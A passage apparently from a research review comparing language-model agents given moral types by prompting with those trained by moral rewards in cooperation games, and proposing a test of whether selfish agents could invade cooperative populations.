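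### Types set by prompt and types set by reward

Zhou and colleagues prompted their agents to be moral, whereas Tennant and colleagues trained theirs to be. Prompting needs no training and can describe a complicated character. GPT-5, acting as a judge, could identify an agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time. However, a user can change an agent's type by rewriting a few lines of the prompt.

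A reward changes the model itself. In Tennant and colleagues' experiments, the utilitarian and deontological models learned to cooperate even though the prompt always asked for the highest possible score. Their training outweighed this selfish instruction, at least in the format they had practised, and the results with swapped names show how much can depend on that format.

Neither kind of study has tested invasion. Zhou and colleagues' simulation has selection, but every type starts with a quarter of the population, and no child differs from its parents. A selfish type therefore never appears as a rare newcomer among established cooperators, and a type that has died out cannot return. Zhu and colleagues added defectors to a cooperative group and compared earnings, which is half of the test, but no agent could copy the more successful strategy. Tennant and colleagues trained their models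 with one partner at a time, so types never competed.

A proper test would put one exploiter among many models trained on the same moral reward, let users switch to whichever agents earned more, and let owners retrain their agents with earnings as the reward. Tennant and colleagues switched models from a selfish reward to a moral one, but market pressure would often push owners to do the reverse. Nobody has measured how quickly a morally trained model would then learn to defect.
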